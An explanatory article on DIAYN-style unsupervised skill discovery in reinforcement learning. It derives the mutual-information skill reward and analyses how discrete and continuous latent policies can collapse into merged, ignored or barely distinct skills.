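# Unsupervised skill-discovery rewards with continuous latents: how DIAYN-style training works and why its policies can end up behaving alike

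## Policies with a latent input, and what counts as distinct behaviour

In unsupervised skill discovery, a branch of reinforcement learning, a program learns a range of behaviours before it is given a task. The usual method gives the program an extra random input and rewards it when an observer could infer that input from what happens next. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known version, DIAYN, in *Diversity Is All You Need*, and used it to train simulated robots that ran, hopped and flipped without any task reward. The same kind of reward has also produced sets of behaviours that look alike, or that differ in ways that aren't useful.

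### The latent-conditioned policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each time step the environment is in a state s, which for a simulated robot is typically a list of joint positions and velocities. The agent takes an action a, such as a set of motor commands, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The policy π(a|s), nearly always a neural network in current work, gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point. Ordinarily, a reward function r(s,a) also returns a number at every step, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) over the steps t. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

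A latent-conditioned policy π(a|s,z) takes a latent z as input along with the state s. The training program draws z from a fixed prior distribution p(z) at the start of each episode and usually holds it constant until the end. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) still uses this setup for both discrete and continuous latents. A skill is the policy's behaviour at a fixed value of z, so a single network can contain many skills. The architecture doesn't guarantee many skills, because the network can also learn weights that cancel the effect of z.

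In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) considered several forms for the latent. A whole number from 1 to n gives n separate policies, a string of n binary digits gives 2ⁿ, and a vector of d real numbers gives infinitely many. They expected neighbouring vectors to produce similar behaviour, and counted this as an advantage because a planner then only has to pick the right neighbourhood. Some similarity between skills is therefore intended when latents are continuous, but it becomes a problem when latents that are far apart also produce nearly the same behaviour.

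Training without a task reward is useful because the reward is often the hardest part to provide. Eysenbach and colleagues point to tasks where the agent receives no reward until it reaches the goal by chance, and to settings where running the robot is easy but a person has to judge each result. An agent that has already practised moving around may learn the eventual task faster. Gregor and colleagues tested this in a small grid world of four rooms, where they placed a reward after varying amounts of unsupervised practice. The agents that had practised collected it significantly sooner than an agent that had not.

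Skills can also serve as building blocks for a higher-level controller, which then chooses among a few behaviours instead of setting every motor. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, trained such a controller to pick one of five or six skills and hold it for ten steps at a time. After training, a person could take the controller's place and steer the robot with one key per skill. They combined the skill reward with a reward for winning a game, so this is not a pure case of skill discovery. A third use is variety. *UpSkill* (2026) applies the idea to language models. The aim is for different latents to produce different solutions to the same problem, which helps when a user can sample several attempts and needs only one to be right.

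### Entropy and mutual information

All of these uses need the latent to make a difference to what happens, and information theory offers a way to measure how much. The entropy of a discrete latent is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

the average uncertainty about z before anyone has seen anything. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If n values are equally likely, the entropy is log n, so raising e to the entropy recovers the number of options. The conditional entropy H(Z|S) is the average uncertainty about z that remains after seeing a state.

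A continuous latent requires the differential entropy h(Z) = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz, which, unlike discrete entropy, can be negative and depends on the units of z. A uniform distribution on an interval of length b has differential entropy log b, which is negative when b is less than 1. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres adds log 1000, about 6.9 nats, even though the uncertainty about the length is the same.

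Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty that seeing the state brings about:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S),

with h in place of H when z is continuous. Here z comes from the prior and S is a state that the policy visits under that z. The quantity is zero when states and latents are independent. For a discrete latent it can never exceed H(Z). A continuous latent has no such ceiling. Suppose z is uniform between −1 and 1, and each state reveals it to within an interval of width 0.02. The mutual information is then log 2 − log 0.02, or about 4.6 nats, and every tenfold gain in precision adds another 2.3.

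The subtraction removes the dependence on units, because a change of scale shifts both terms equally. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes mutual information as invariant to reparameterisation, meaning that its value stays the same when either variable is relabelled or stretched in a reversible way. This invariance is useful for comparing measurements but is a serious limitation for telling a large movement from a tiny one.

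Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(S) − H(S|Z). A high value requires states that vary widely across latents and little within each one. *UpSkill* describes its objective this way, as a pressure to cover more solutions while keeping each latent reproducible. Gregor and colleagues wrote the quantity both ways and optimised the version that starts from H(Z), because the other requires the overall probability of each state, which can be obtained only by summing over every latent. The H(Z) version instead requires predicting the latent from the state, which is easier and which a neural network can learn to do.

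### The lower bound

The derivation takes a few lines. By definition H(Z|S) = −E[log p(z|s)], where E denotes the average over latents drawn from the prior and states visited under them. Hence

I(S;Z) = H(Z) + E[log p(z|s)].

The difficulty lies in p(z|s), the true probability of each latent given a state. Computing it exactly would mean knowing how often every latent leads to that state. So the method brings in a substitute, the discriminator q(z|s), which is a model trained on pairs of visited states and the latents that produced them. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm gives

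log p(z|s) = log q(z|s) + log [p(z|s) / q(z|s)].

Now take the average. For any one state, the average of the last term under p(z|s) is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p(z|s) to q(z|s), a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This yields an exact identity, which Poole and colleagues state in general form:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)] + E[KL(p(z|s) ‖ q(z|s))].

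A KL divergence is never negative. The logarithm is concave, so the average of log(q/p) under p cannot exceed the logarithm of the average of q/p, and that average is at most 1. Dropping the KL term therefore leaves a quantity that can only be too small:

I(S;Z) ≥ H(Z) + E[log q(z|s)].

This is the Barber–Agakov bound, published in 2003. Its gap equals the average KL divergence between the true p(z|s) and the discriminator's q(z|s), so it is zero when the two agree on every state the policy visits.

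Since H(Z) = −E[log p(z)], the right-hand side is the average of log q(z|s) − log p(z). A program can compute this difference at each visited state and use it as the skill reward. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes training as two alternating steps. One fits the discriminator to recent episodes, which narrows the gap between the two sides without changing the mutual information. The other improves the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and only this step changes which states the agent visits.

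In an example from Gregor and colleagues, the first of three options always ends in one state, and the other two both end in a second state. If all three are equally likely, H(Z) is log 3, or 1.10 nats. A perfect discriminator assigns probability 1 to the first option in the first state and ½ to each of the other two in the second. E[log q(z|s)] is then two thirds of log ½, or −0.46, and the bound equals the true mutual information of 0.64 nats. An untrained discriminator that assigns one third to every option in both states gives a bound of zero for the same behaviour. A low skill reward can therefore mean either that the skills are alike or that the discriminator has not yet learned to tell them apart.

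These ideas come from empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as the channel capacity from an agent's actuators to its sensors, which is the largest mutual information the agent can achieve between its actions and what it later perceives. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, used the lower bound to estimate empowerment in larger problems, for action sequences fixed in advance. Variational Intrinsic Control replaced those sequences with latent-conditioned policies that react to each state, and measured the mutual information between the latent and the episode's final state.

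### Three ways of not being distinct

A lamp with a four-button remote control can serve as an example. Someone out of sight presses a button at random. The button represents the latent, and the light represents the state. If the buttons produce red, green, blue and white light, an onlooker can always tell which one was pressed, and the mutual information is log 4, about 1.39 nats, the maximum for four equally likely buttons. This arrangement can go wrong in three ways. The literature has no settled names for them, so the names below are only for convenience.

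**Ignored latent.** A policy can learn to disregard z, like a lamp that glows white whichever button is pressed because the remote's battery is flat. Seeing the light doesn't help an onlooker guess the button, and seeing the policy's states doesn't help a discriminator guess z. H(Z|S) therefore equals H(Z), and the mutual information is zero. The best discriminator returns the prior, so the skill reward is also zero.

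Suppose a policy has four equally likely skills, two of which produce distinct behaviours while the other two behave identically. The discriminator can only guess between the identical pair, which is sampled half the time. This lowers the mutual information between skill and behaviour by half of log 2, from log 4 (about 1.39 nats) to about 1.04 nats. The two skills may have merged because training stopped too early, or because the environment allows only three distinguishable behaviours, in which case more training would not separate them. A continuous latent can merge in the same way over a whole range of values, but its mutual information has no fixed maximum, so the loss is harder to infer from its value.

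**Small-difference skills.** The four buttons give white light at 80, 81, 82 and 83 per cent of full brightness. The settings look the same to anyone in the room, but a light meter reading identifies the button every time, so the mutual information is again log 4, as it was for the four colours. The formula contains the probabilities of states but no measure of the distance between them, so stretching the brightness scale until the settings looked very different would not increase the mutual information.

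Gregor and colleagues wrote that options leading to very similar states should not count as different. Their objective achieves this when the final states overlap, as in the example of the three options, but options whose final states are similar and never overlap still count as fully different. Eysenbach and colleagues also noted that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. Rho and colleagues argue that mutual information mainly determines which behaviour belongs to which latent, and that something else, such as imitation data or the rules of a game, has to determine which behaviours arise in the first place. They offer this as an interpretation of five existing methods rather than the result of a controlled test, but the lamp calculation supports it for the bare objective.

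If the lamp flickers by several per cent, the meter can no longer separate a setting of 81 from one of 82, so the settings must be further apart to show which button was pressed. DIAYN uses this effect by rewarding randomness in the agent's actions alongside the skill reward, in the hope that skills will spread out if they must remain recognisable despite that randomness.

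## DIAYN with a fixed list of skills

DIAYN builds this randomness into its objective. Eysenbach and colleagues wanted the latent to determine which states the agent visits. They also wanted an observer to read the latent from those states and not from the actions, and the actions to be otherwise as random as possible. With A standing for the action, training maximises

I(S;Z) + H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S).

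I(S;Z) is the mutual information between states and latents. H[A|S] is the entropy of the action given the state when all the skills are pooled, so it is high when the pooled skills act unpredictably. I(A;Z|S) is the mutual information between the action and the latent given the state, and the objective penalises it by subtracting it.

By definition, I(A;Z|S) = H[A|S] − H[A|S,Z]. Substituting this cancels H[A|S] and leaves

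H[Z] − H[Z|S] + H[A|S,Z].

H[Z] depends only on the prior, and choosing uniformly from a list of N skills maximises it at log N. The second term improves as states become easier to match to skills, and training replaces it with a lower bound computed from the discriminator. H[A|S,Z] measures how random the actions are within each skill. Eysenbach and colleagues multiplied this last term by 0.1, which they chose by experiment, and a textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still presents the method with an adjustable weight on this term. The small weight also reduces the penalty on actions that reveal the skill, because training now maximises I(S;Z) + 0.1 × (H[A|S] − I(A;Z|S)).

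*Diversity Is All You Need* has the discriminator judge states rather than actions because some actions have no visible effect. An onlooker can't tell how hard a robot arm grips a cup if the cup doesn't move. *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam et al., 2018) gives a more practical reason: if the discriminator saw the actions, the agent could signal its latent through them and ignore the environment. A robot could send one motor a slightly different command for each skill and earn the full reward. Hiding the actions only partly removes this shortcut, because a robot's state usually includes its joint angles and velocities, and a slight movement of one joint can carry the same signal.

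### The training loop

The algorithm that Eysenbach and colleagues published runs as follows:

1. Draw a skill z from the uniform list, along with a starting state, and keep z for the whole episode.
2. Sample an action from π(a|s,z) and apply it, which moves the environment to a new state s′.
3. Evaluate the discriminator on s′ and set the reward to log q(z|s′) − log p(z).
4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic to raise this reward.
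5. Update the discriminator by gradient descent to raise q(z|s′) for the skill that was running.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the episode ends. Soft actor-critic is a general reinforcement learning algorithm from 2018 that adds action entropy to whatever reward it receives, so the third term of the objective needs no separate code. The networks take as input the state followed by the latent, which is a list of N numbers with a 1 in the position of the chosen skill and 0 elsewhere. Eysenbach and colleagues used 300 hidden units instead of the original soft actor-critic's 128, because they needed larger networks to learn many diverse skills.

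Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), by Gregor and colleagues, scores only the end of an episode, while DIAYN scores every state. As a result, according to *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021), VIC's skills vary in where they end up, while DIAYN's vary more in the path they take. Scoring every state also gives the policy feedback sooner.

Subtracting log p(z) matters when the agent can end an episode early. With a uniform prior over N skills, the subtraction adds the constant log N to the reward at each step. This would not affect which policy is best if all episodes had the same length, but the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, ends its episode by falling over. Since the logarithm of a probability is never positive, a reward of log q(z|s) alone would penalize every further step, and the best policy would be to fall at once. With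 50 skills and a discriminator that assigns probability 0.9 to the right one, the reward per step is −0.11 without the constant and 3.81 with it.

Eysenbach and colleagues give a second argument for adding the constant log N to the reward at each step. Suppose every skill eventually reaches the same dead end, such as a state where all the robot's sensors are broken, and the discriminator can only guess. An endless episode would then keep giving a reward of log(1/N), or −log N, at every step. Adding log N to the reward at each step before the cut-off affects the choice of policy in the same way as subtracting log N for each step after it. They note that the constant can be left out in mountain car, a standard test in which finishing early is desirable.

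With the constant included, the reward is positive only when the discriminator does better than chance. If the discriminator assigns the right skill a probability of 0.001, the reward for that step is −3.0.

### How much the reward falls when skills merge

With 50 skills the reward can't exceed log 50, or 3.91 nats per step, and it reaches that only when the discriminator is both certain and right. Suppose that two of the 50 share one behaviour and the other 48 are fully distinct. The best discriminator assigns ½ to each of the pair, which lowers their reward by log 2, or 0.693. Those two skills account for 2 of every 50 episodes, so the average reward falls by only

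2/50 × 0.693 = 0.028,

from 3.91 to 3.88. A developer watching the average during training would hardly notice. The loss from one merged pair also shrinks as the list grows. Even if all 50 skills merged into 25 pairs, the average would still be 3.22, or 82 per cent of the maximum.

The loss is larger for the two skills, at 18 per cent of their reward. Whether this separates them depends on the discriminator. If it assigns a higher probability to one skill in some part of the region they share, training pushes that skill towards that part and the other away from it. If it assigns ½ to each throughout the region, neither skill gets more reward by moving within it.

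If the policy ignores the latent, the skill reward is zero in every state and gives the policy update no signal. The entropy term doesn't help, because a policy can maximize it by choosing actions uniformly at random for every latent. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem because the skills need the discriminator's output to become diverse, but the discriminator can't learn to tell them apart until they are diverse.

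Training in DIAYN's experiments did move past this point, most likely because a network with random initial weights already responds a little differently to each latent. If the discriminator's probability for skill 7 rises from 0.020 to 0.021 in one corner of a room, skill 7 gets a reward of log 1.05, or about 0.05, for being there. Training then sends skill 7 to that corner more often, which raises the discriminator's probability further and increases the reward.

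### The optimum in a gridworld

Eysenbach and colleagues worked out the best possible skills for a simple case, in which an agent on an N × N grid moves up, down, left or right and stays where it is if it tries to leave. One of the two skills covers the top half evenly and the other covers the bottom half evenly, so the skill can be identified from any square the agent occupies. H[Z|S] is then zero and H[Z] is log 2, and no pair of skills can do better on those two terms.

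With the entropy term included, the even split is no longer quite optimal, because a skill must avoid crossing the border and so its actions there are less random. Eysenbach and colleagues put the shortfall at (log 4)/(2N) for an N × N grid, which is about 0.07 nats when N is 10 and approaches zero as the grid grows. The same calculation suggests that skills will favor short borders, which reduce entropy less than long ones. The objective is therefore higher when the skills divide an oblong room across its narrow dimension, or divide two rooms at the doorway between them.

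The paper's main text calls the even partition the "unique optimum", but its proof shows only that the partition is an optimum. The proof covers two skills with the entropy weight at zero, and it assumes that an episode's states match the skill's long-run distribution, as they would if episodes never ended. Under those conditions, many other pairs of skills score equally well. For example, one skill could push against the wall in a corner square forever while the other does the same in the next square. An observer could always tell them apart, so this pair also scores log 2, even though together the skills occupy only two squares of the grid.

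Whether the skills spread out therefore depends entirely on the entropy term. Two skills that always push against the wall have no action entropy, while the even partition has nearly log 4, or 1.39 nats. At DIAYN's weight of 0.1, the difference comes to about 0.14 nats, compared with 0.69 for being distinguishable. On a grid, random actions move the agent around, so the entropy term is enough to make the even partition better. On a robot with many joints, random motor commands may largely cancel out, which would let a skill act randomly without going far.

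Even an optimal set of skills can fail to discover an important fact about the environment. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) built a five-state environment with one unknown fact about how it works, which only one of the possible first actions reveals. They solved DIAYN's objective exactly, with no learned discriminator, and found that every optimal set of skills discovers the fact with probability at most ½. DIAYN rewards information about the latent, which the agent's own program drew, but doesn't reward information about the environment by itself.

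### What the trained skills did

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested DIAYN on a point that starts at the centre of a square box and can move up to a tenth of the box's width per step in each direction. The six skills they trained moved away from one another. In a second test, the agent started in a narrow hallway leading to a large room. The skills overlapped in the hallway, where no discriminator could separate them, but they still learned to leave it and then spread out. Reinforcement learning maximises the total reward over the episode, so a few unrewarded steps are acceptable if later steps earn enough reward. Skills can therefore overlap at first, even though the discriminator judges single states.

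On two classic control tasks, some skills solved the standard problem without ever receiving its reward, and they did so in different ways. Several balanced a pole on a moving cart, for example, but at different places along the track or with different rhythms. The larger tests used three simulated robots:

- The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over.
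- The hopper learned to balance, to hop in both directions and to dive.
- The ant, a four-legged robot whose state is a list of 111 numbers, learned to jump and to walk along curved paths.

Most of the ant's walking skills moved in arcs, and none walked in a straight line. An arc is as easy to recognise as a straight line, so the skill reward favours neither. The ant's standard task, however, rewards running forwards and adds a bonus for staying upright. Untrained skills that did nothing scored close to 1,000 on it, and no trained skill scored higher by running straight ahead.

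Eysenbach and colleagues scored every skill on the robots' standard tasks as evidence of diversity and found wide spreads. With some skills the hopper fell immediately and scored below 100, while with others it stood or hopped for the whole episode and scored at least 1,000. A wide spread shows that some skills differ a great deal, but not that all of them do, because two skills with the same score may be duplicates and two with different scores may differ only in speed. They also tested whether the skills could imitate recorded behavior. Given a recorded sequence of states, the program picked the skill that the discriminator rated most likely to have produced it. On the half-cheetah this worked for standing upright, flipping and landing on its face, but no skill could reproduce a handstand.

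"Diversity Is All You Need" tests the entropy term by varying its weight for a point that steers and sets its own forward speed inside a box. With a small weight, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large parts of the box unvisited. A larger weight made the skills visit more varied states, but raising it further added so much randomness that they became hard to tell apart. The weight is therefore a compromise between visiting varied states and keeping the skills distinct. Its effect also depends on the learning algorithm. Achiam and colleagues retrained DIAYN with a simpler policy-gradient method in place of soft actor-critic and got behaviours that were less mobile overall. They attributed this to differences in how the two algorithms maximise entropy.

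A designer can also choose which differences between skills are rewarded, by giving the discriminator only some function f(s) of the state. The reward becomes log q(z|f(s)) − log p(z), so differences that f leaves out earn nothing. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this on a navigation task in which the ant had to visit five waypoints in order and received a reward only on reaching each one. A higher-level controller chose a skill and held it for 100 steps. Controllers using ordinary DIAYN skills did better than three methods without a hierarchy, and they did better still when the discriminator had been given only the ant's centre of mass. Later work on the ant used its x–y position in the same way. As Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge, the method is then no longer fully unsupervised, since a person has chosen to reward differences in position rather than posture.

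### Learning the prior, and the loss of most skills

DIAYN's uniform prior was a response to the first documented collapse of this kind of training. In VIC's general form, the program also learns the prior. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) describes the training loop. The program samples an option (VIC's word for a skill) from the current prior, follows it to its end, trains the discriminator on the result, calculates the reward, and uses it to update both the policy and the prior. Options that earn more reward become more likely to be sampled again.

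To see where this leads, write ℓ(z) for the average of log q(z|s) over the states that skill z visits. The best prior for the current skills and discriminator maximises

Σ p(z) [ℓ(z) − log p(z)],

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier for the constraint, makes log p(z) equal to ℓ(z) plus a constant. Hence

p(z) ∝ exp(ℓ(z)).

A skill's share of the episodes is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities that the discriminator assigns to it.

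Suppose that early in training, 5 of 50 skills are already distinct and the other 45 still behave identically. The best discriminator assigns the running skill probability 1 if it is one of the 5, and 1/45 if it is one of the 45. The formula then gives each of the 5 distinct skills a sixth of the episodes and splits the remaining sixth among the other 45. This update increases the objective, because the mutual information rises from 0.49 nats to log 6, or 1.79. But each of the 45 skills that most need practice now runs once in 270 episodes instead of once in 50 under a uniform prior, which is less than a fifth as often.

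Learning the distribution over skills would be the right answer if the behaviours never changed. Alternating between the best discriminator and the best prior is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard way of calculating a channel's capacity. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, show that the exact optimum gives positive probability only to the policies whose state distributions lie furthest from the average. But the program settles on a distribution while the skills are still forming. It samples the more diverse skills more often, so only those receive the training to improve. The DIAYN paper calls this a Matthew effect, after the sociologist Robert Merton's term for advantages that lead to further advantages.

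Eysenbach and colleagues measured the collapse with the effective number of skills, exp(H[Z]), which is 50 when the program picks 50 skills equally often. They compared fixed and learned priors on the half-cheetah, the pole-balancing task and mountain car. Learning the prior cut the effective number about tenfold, and on the half-cheetah the program soon sampled only a few skills.

*Diversity Is All You Need* labels the learned-prior version VIC in its comparison, which is a little unfair to the original VIC. Gregor and colleagues described the learned prior as part of their algorithm, but they also suggested keeping the prior fixed and used a uniform prior over 30 options in their gridworld test. Achiam and colleagues pointed this out in 2018 and treated the fixed prior as VIC's standard form. A later variant, *IR-VIC* (2019), also fixes the prior and cites DIAYN for the choice. So the experiment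 is good evidence against learning the prior during training, but it doesn't show that VIC as first tested had collapsed.

### What a uniform prior leaves open

A uniform prior guarantees each of 50 skills an equal chance of running in every episode, about 20 in every 1,000, however poor it is at the start. That repairs the sampling. It also makes exp(H[Z]) useless as a measure of behaviour, because the value is 50 by construction even if the policy ignores its latent. Strouse and colleagues use the average skill reward instead. They raise 2 to the average reward in bits, which is the same as exp(average reward) in nats. For 50 latents and the best possible discriminator, the two measures compare as follows:

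| Behaviour of the 50 skills | exp(H[Z]) | Average reward (nats) | exp(average reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct | 50 | 3.91 | 50 |
| Two merged, 48 distinct | 50 | 3.88 | 48.6 |
| Merged into 25 pairs | 50 | 3.22 | 25 |
| 5 distinct, 45 identical, uniform prior | 50 | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| 5 distinct, 45 identical, learned prior | 11.3 | 1.79 | 6 |
| Latent ignored | 50 | 0 | 1 |

The reward-based measure detects merged skills and ignored latents. Like the mutual information it estimates, it can't detect small-difference skills.

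By this measure, training with a uniform prior can produce far fewer skills than the list contains. Strouse and colleagues trained 128 skills in a gridworld of four rooms, using a simplified reward that scores only the final state. The agent could reach 103 different squares within an episode, so at most 103 skills could be fully distinct. Training produced fewer than 30 effective skills, and the agent barely left the first room. They traced this to the low rewards that a discriminator gives in states it has not seen before, a problem that changing the prior would not fix.

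Achiam and colleagues found that DIAYN, VIC and their own method, which judges whole trajectories, all worked poorly with a uniform prior over a long list of skills. They got better results by starting with a short list and lengthening it by about half whenever the discriminator gave the right skill a probability of roughly 0.86. Training became faster and more stable, and a simple point robot learned hundreds of behaviours that the discriminator could separate. But the range of behaviours showed no large or consistent change, and they warned that a longer list might only divide existing behaviours more finely.

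*Unsupervised Curricula for Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jabri, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes a related risk when the state is a camera image. Images offer many easy ways to tell episodes apart, so a policy rewarded only for how recognisable its behaviour is may abandon whole kinds of behaviour for whatever is easiest to recognise.

A uniform prior can also lower the mutual information. In the earlier example of three options, two of which always end in the same state, equal probabilities give 0.64 nats. Removing one of the duplicates raises this to log 2, or 0.69. *Direct then Diffuse* (Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2021) uses this observation to keep the prior uniform but vary the number of skills. It adds skills while every one stays above a minimum level of recognisability, and otherwise removes the least recognisable. This deals with duplicates directly, but someone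 has to choose the threshold, and a skill that is merely slow to develop may be lost.

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that fixing a uniform prior over a continuous latent loses no generality, because the policy can reproduce the effect of any other prior by relabelling its skills. The uniform prior therefore can't prevent skills from merging. A policy can assign nine tenths of the latent's range to a single behaviour, and the agent will then behave that way in nine episodes out of ten, as it would under a learned prior that favoured that behaviour.

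## Continuous latents and the factored Gaussian reward

A list of skills has a fixed length, chosen before training. A short list leaves out behaviours, but a long one takes more training to learn. Imagawa, Hiraoka and Tsuruoka (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Continuous Skills on a Sphere*, trained DIAYN on the simulated ant with 10, 20 and 40 skills, and learning slowed with each increase. With 40 skills, the discriminator began to distinguish them only after about 5 million steps. When the ant then always took its most probable action, it didn't travel in any direction.

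A continuous latent has no preset number of values, and it lets a user request a skill between two others. Hansen, Dabney and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* that the best skill for a later task probably lies between the ones practised in training. If skill 17 in a discrete set walks at 0.5 metres per second and skill 18 at 1.0, there is no label for 0.8. Combining half of each label would give the network an input it never received in training. With a real-valued latent, every point in between is an ordinary input.

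The drawback is that neighbouring latents have to share what they learn. A continuous prior practically never produces the same latent twice, so the policy can learn only because training at z = 0.50 also changes what the network does at z = 0.51. This sharing makes interpolation possible, but it also makes it easy for a range of latents to settle on one behaviour. In *Discovering Mixture Skills for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue that a full list of discrete skills forces unrelated behaviours to share a label, while a single continuous distribution of latents lets very different behaviours blend together.

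*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) reports that DIAYN's inventors found uniform and Gaussian latents to work worse than a discrete list of skills. *Diversity Is All You Need* describes experiments only with discrete lists and doesn't include this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Deriving the reward

The skill reward is still log q(z|s) − log p(z), but p and q are now probability densities. The usual prior is N(0, I), which makes the d coordinates of the latent independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A factored Gaussian discriminator takes a state and returns a mean μᵢ(s) and a standard deviation σᵢ(s) for each coordinate. The two log densities are

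log p(z) = −Σ [zᵢ²/2 + ½ log 2π],

log q(z|s) = −Σ [(zᵢ − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ + ½ log 2π].

Subtracting one from the other cancels the constants and gives the reward for a single step:

r = Σ [zᵢ²/2 − (zᵢ − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²) − log σᵢ].

The first term depends only on the latent, so it stays the same throughout an episode. The middle term penalises the discriminator's error relative to its predicted standard deviation, and the last term rewards a small standard deviation. For a latent coordinate of 0.8, a predicted mean of 0.75 and a predicted standard deviation of 0.1, the three terms are 0.32, −0.125 and 2.30, which gives a reward of about 2.5 nats. If the predicted mean is off by 0.3 instead, the middle term becomes −4.5 and the reward falls to −1.9. With a predicted standard deviation of 0.3, the same error would give a reward of +1.0.

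Call the discriminator calibrated if, in every state, μᵢ is the true average of zᵢ and σᵢ² is the true average squared error. The average of zᵢ² under the prior is 1, so the first term averages ½. The average of (zᵢ − μᵢ)²/σᵢ² is also 1, so the middle term averages −½. The two cancel, and the average reward is

−Σ E[log σᵢ(s)].

A coordinate that the state gives no information about has σᵢ = 1 and adds nothing to the reward. A coordinate with σᵢ = 0.1 adds 2.3 nats, and one with σᵢ = 0.01 adds 4.6. The reward has no upper bound, like the mutual information it estimates.

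Because the reward is a sum, precision in one coordinate can make up for ignoring another. A policy that reveals both of its latent coordinates to within 0.1 earns 4.6 nats per step, the same as a policy that ignores one coordinate and reveals the other to within 0.01. A developer can distinguish the two policies by checking each σᵢ separately, but not from the total reward alone.

Because the reward for precision is unlimited, skills that differ only slightly can still earn a high reward. If a state variable equals a·z plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, the mutual information is ½ log(1 + a²/τ²), which depends only on the ratio of the movement to the noise. One ant might spread its skills over metres of floor with centimetres of noise, while another might spread them over hundredths of a radian in one knee with noise of ten-thousandths of a radian. Both have a ratio of 100 and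 earn 4.6 nats. Either ant can earn another 2.3 nats by moving ten times as far or cutting its noise to a tenth.

DIAYN's entropy term is meant to discourage the policy from reducing its action noise, but at its usual weight it has little effect here. Reducing the standard deviation of a motor command tenfold lowers its entropy by 2.3 nats, which at a weight of 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.23. If that motor's noise is what blurs the latent, the skill reward rises by up to 2.3. With continuous latents and a learned variance, further noise reduction keeps raising the skill reward. With a discrete list of skills, it stops doing so once the discriminator is certain, and the entropy term can then push the skills apart.

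A discriminator that predicts a small standard deviation also makes the reward erratic. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.01, an error of 0.1 lowers the reward by 50 nats in a single step. Implementations therefore usually set a minimum standard deviation or, more simply, use a fixed one.

### Fixing the variance

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, write continuous DIAYN with every σᵢ set to 1. The network then has only the mean to learn, and the reward is

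r = −½‖z − μ(s)‖² + ½‖z‖².

The last term is constant within an episode and often appears as "const" in descriptions of the method. If an episode can end early, leaving the term out brings back the falling-hopper problem, because the remaining reward is never positive.

With unit variance, the average reward is at most d/2 nats, because the average of ‖z‖² under the prior is d and a squared error can't be negative. For a two-dimensional latent this limit is 1 nat, which corresponds to e¹ ≈ 2.7 separate skills, even for a perfect policy with infinitely many distinct behaviours.

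A policy can also get most of that nat with only a few distinct behaviours. If it uses only the signs of its two latent coordinates, it has four behaviours. The best guess for each coordinate is then 0.80 or −0.80, which removes 64 per cent of the squared error and yields 0.64 nats. If the policy divides each coordinate into four equally likely ranges, it has 16 behaviours and gets 0.86 nats. All finer distinctions together add the remaining 0.14. Merging skills can therefore reduce the reward even less here than it does with a long list of skills.

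The policy can still learn fine distinctions despite the low ceiling. If every state can be reached without noise, the best policy still makes μ(s) equal z exactly. Using a different fixed spread c divides the squared error by c² and otherwise only adds a constant, so when episodes have equal length it only changes the weight of the skill reward relative to the entropy term. However, the low ceiling makes the reward a poor measure of how many distinct behaviours the policy has learned, since an average of 0.95 nats out of 1 could come from a few dozen behaviours or from a continuum.

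A learned variance helps when some parts of the state are harder to control than others. Choi and colleagues tested a simple case in which the latent is a target position for a moving point and the mean is the point's actual position, so training only had to fit the spreads. A random wind pushed the point along one axis. The fitted spread was 0.368 on the calm axis and 1.648 on the windy one, so the reward penalised an error on the calm axis several times as heavily as an equal error on the windy one. In a ten-dimensional version, the point reached its targets on the calm axis sooner than with equal, fixed spreads, which would have kept penalising the policy for errors caused by the wind.

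### What factoring loses

The factored Gaussian treats the latent coordinates as independent once the state is known. This can be badly wrong even when the coordinates are independent in the prior. Suppose that the latent has two coordinates and the state reveals only their sum, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. The sum has variance 2, so the true mutual information is

½ log(1 + 2/0.01) = 2.65 nats.

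Someone who sees a sum of 1 knows that z₁ and z₂ lie close to a particular line. They might be 0.5 and 0.5, or 2 and −1, but not 2 and 2. The factored discriminator can't represent a sloping line. It has to describe each coordinate by itself, and given the sum, each still has a variance of about 0.50. The most it can certify is

2 × (−½ log 0.5025) = 0.69 nats.

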